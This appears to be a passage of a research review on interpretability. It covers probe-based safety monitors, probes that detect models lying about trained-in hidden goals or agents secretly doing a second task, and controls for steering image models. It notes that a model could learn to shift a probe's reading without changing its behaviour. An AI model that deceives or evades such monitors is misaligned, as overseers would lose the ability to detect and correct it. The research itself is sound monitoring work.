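A monitor can flag an answer for a person to check or stop an action before it happens, without having to correct the model. Failures of steering therefore aren't direct evidence against monitoring. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues for judging interpretability partly by what its explanations let people do, and a reliable warning would meet that standard. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes as safety monitors that can often detect problems earlier and with less computation than classifiers that read text.

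The strongest recent evidence comes from *Telling FIBS*, in which Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 conversations labelled by whether the model said something it had reason to believe was false. To monitor an agent, they added a question after each action, such as whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". In a test where agents secretly worked on a second task, the best probe had an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning.

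In another of their tests, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, but researchers had trained only one to have it, so nobody could tell from the text which was lying. The probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. This answers part of the objection about invisible properties, because the researchers knew how they had trained each model and could check the probe without relying on what the models said.

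It is less clear how well this would work on deception that nobody trained into a model. Smith and colleagues argue that models trained to deceive leave much the same doubts about motives and beliefs. Most of the training conversations were also artificial, and only 5.5% included any reasoning. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that some earlier deception probes also responded to stories about deception. The main models that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested, such as Qwen3.5, are autoregressive models, not diffusion models.

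It still matters for a monitor whether a probe reads the features that cause a behaviour, because the probe's reading can change while the behaviour stays mostly the same. When Tiwari and colleagues removed features that only the probe relied on, its reading shifted by 24%, but few answers changed. Random noise also made the probe for DiffuCoder less accurate, while the model's pass rate stayed fairly stable. A model under pressure to avoid detection could perhaps learn to change the reading without changing its behaviour.

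It is therefore still unclear whether probes are useful for diffusion language models. To show that they are, researchers would need to demonstrate that a probe catches errors or lies that the model's confidence and visible text don't reveal.

### What would make image results more convincing?

Random directions are the simplest control, and Kwon and colleagues already used them on faces. In the medical study, changing random concepts in a second model, Steerling-8B, corrected 26 of 85 missed cases, while changing concepts chosen for relevance corrected 17. Without the random comparison, those 17 corrections could have looked like evidence for the chosen concepts.

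Researchers can use untrained networks to check feature labels. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that SAEs trained on language models with random weights could get similar interpretability scores to SAEs trained on real models. In tests on image features, however, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that some scores clearly distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones, while others barely did. Researchers who label features in Flux could run the same labelling procedure on a copy with random weights and compare the results.

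Researchers should also compare steering with prompting for the same change. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that prompting beat every steering method it tested on two language models. *Steering LLMs?* narrowed the gap for SAEs, but noted that the comparison can seem unfair because the models were trained to follow instructions. For images, *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compares each steered picture with one the model draws from the same seed when prompted for the attribute. The most useful cases are those where prompting fails, such as when Flux is asked for a white stop sign and tends to draw a red one.

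Finally, researchers need to measure what else an edit changes. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* criticises earlier tests that removed "car" from a model and then checked only whether it still drew cars. Sadeghi and Becker compare edits at strengths that disturb unrelated text equally, and their method could also work for images. Researchers could measure how much each edit changes the predicted noise on unrelated prompts, adjust the strengths to make these changes equal, and then compare how well the edits work.
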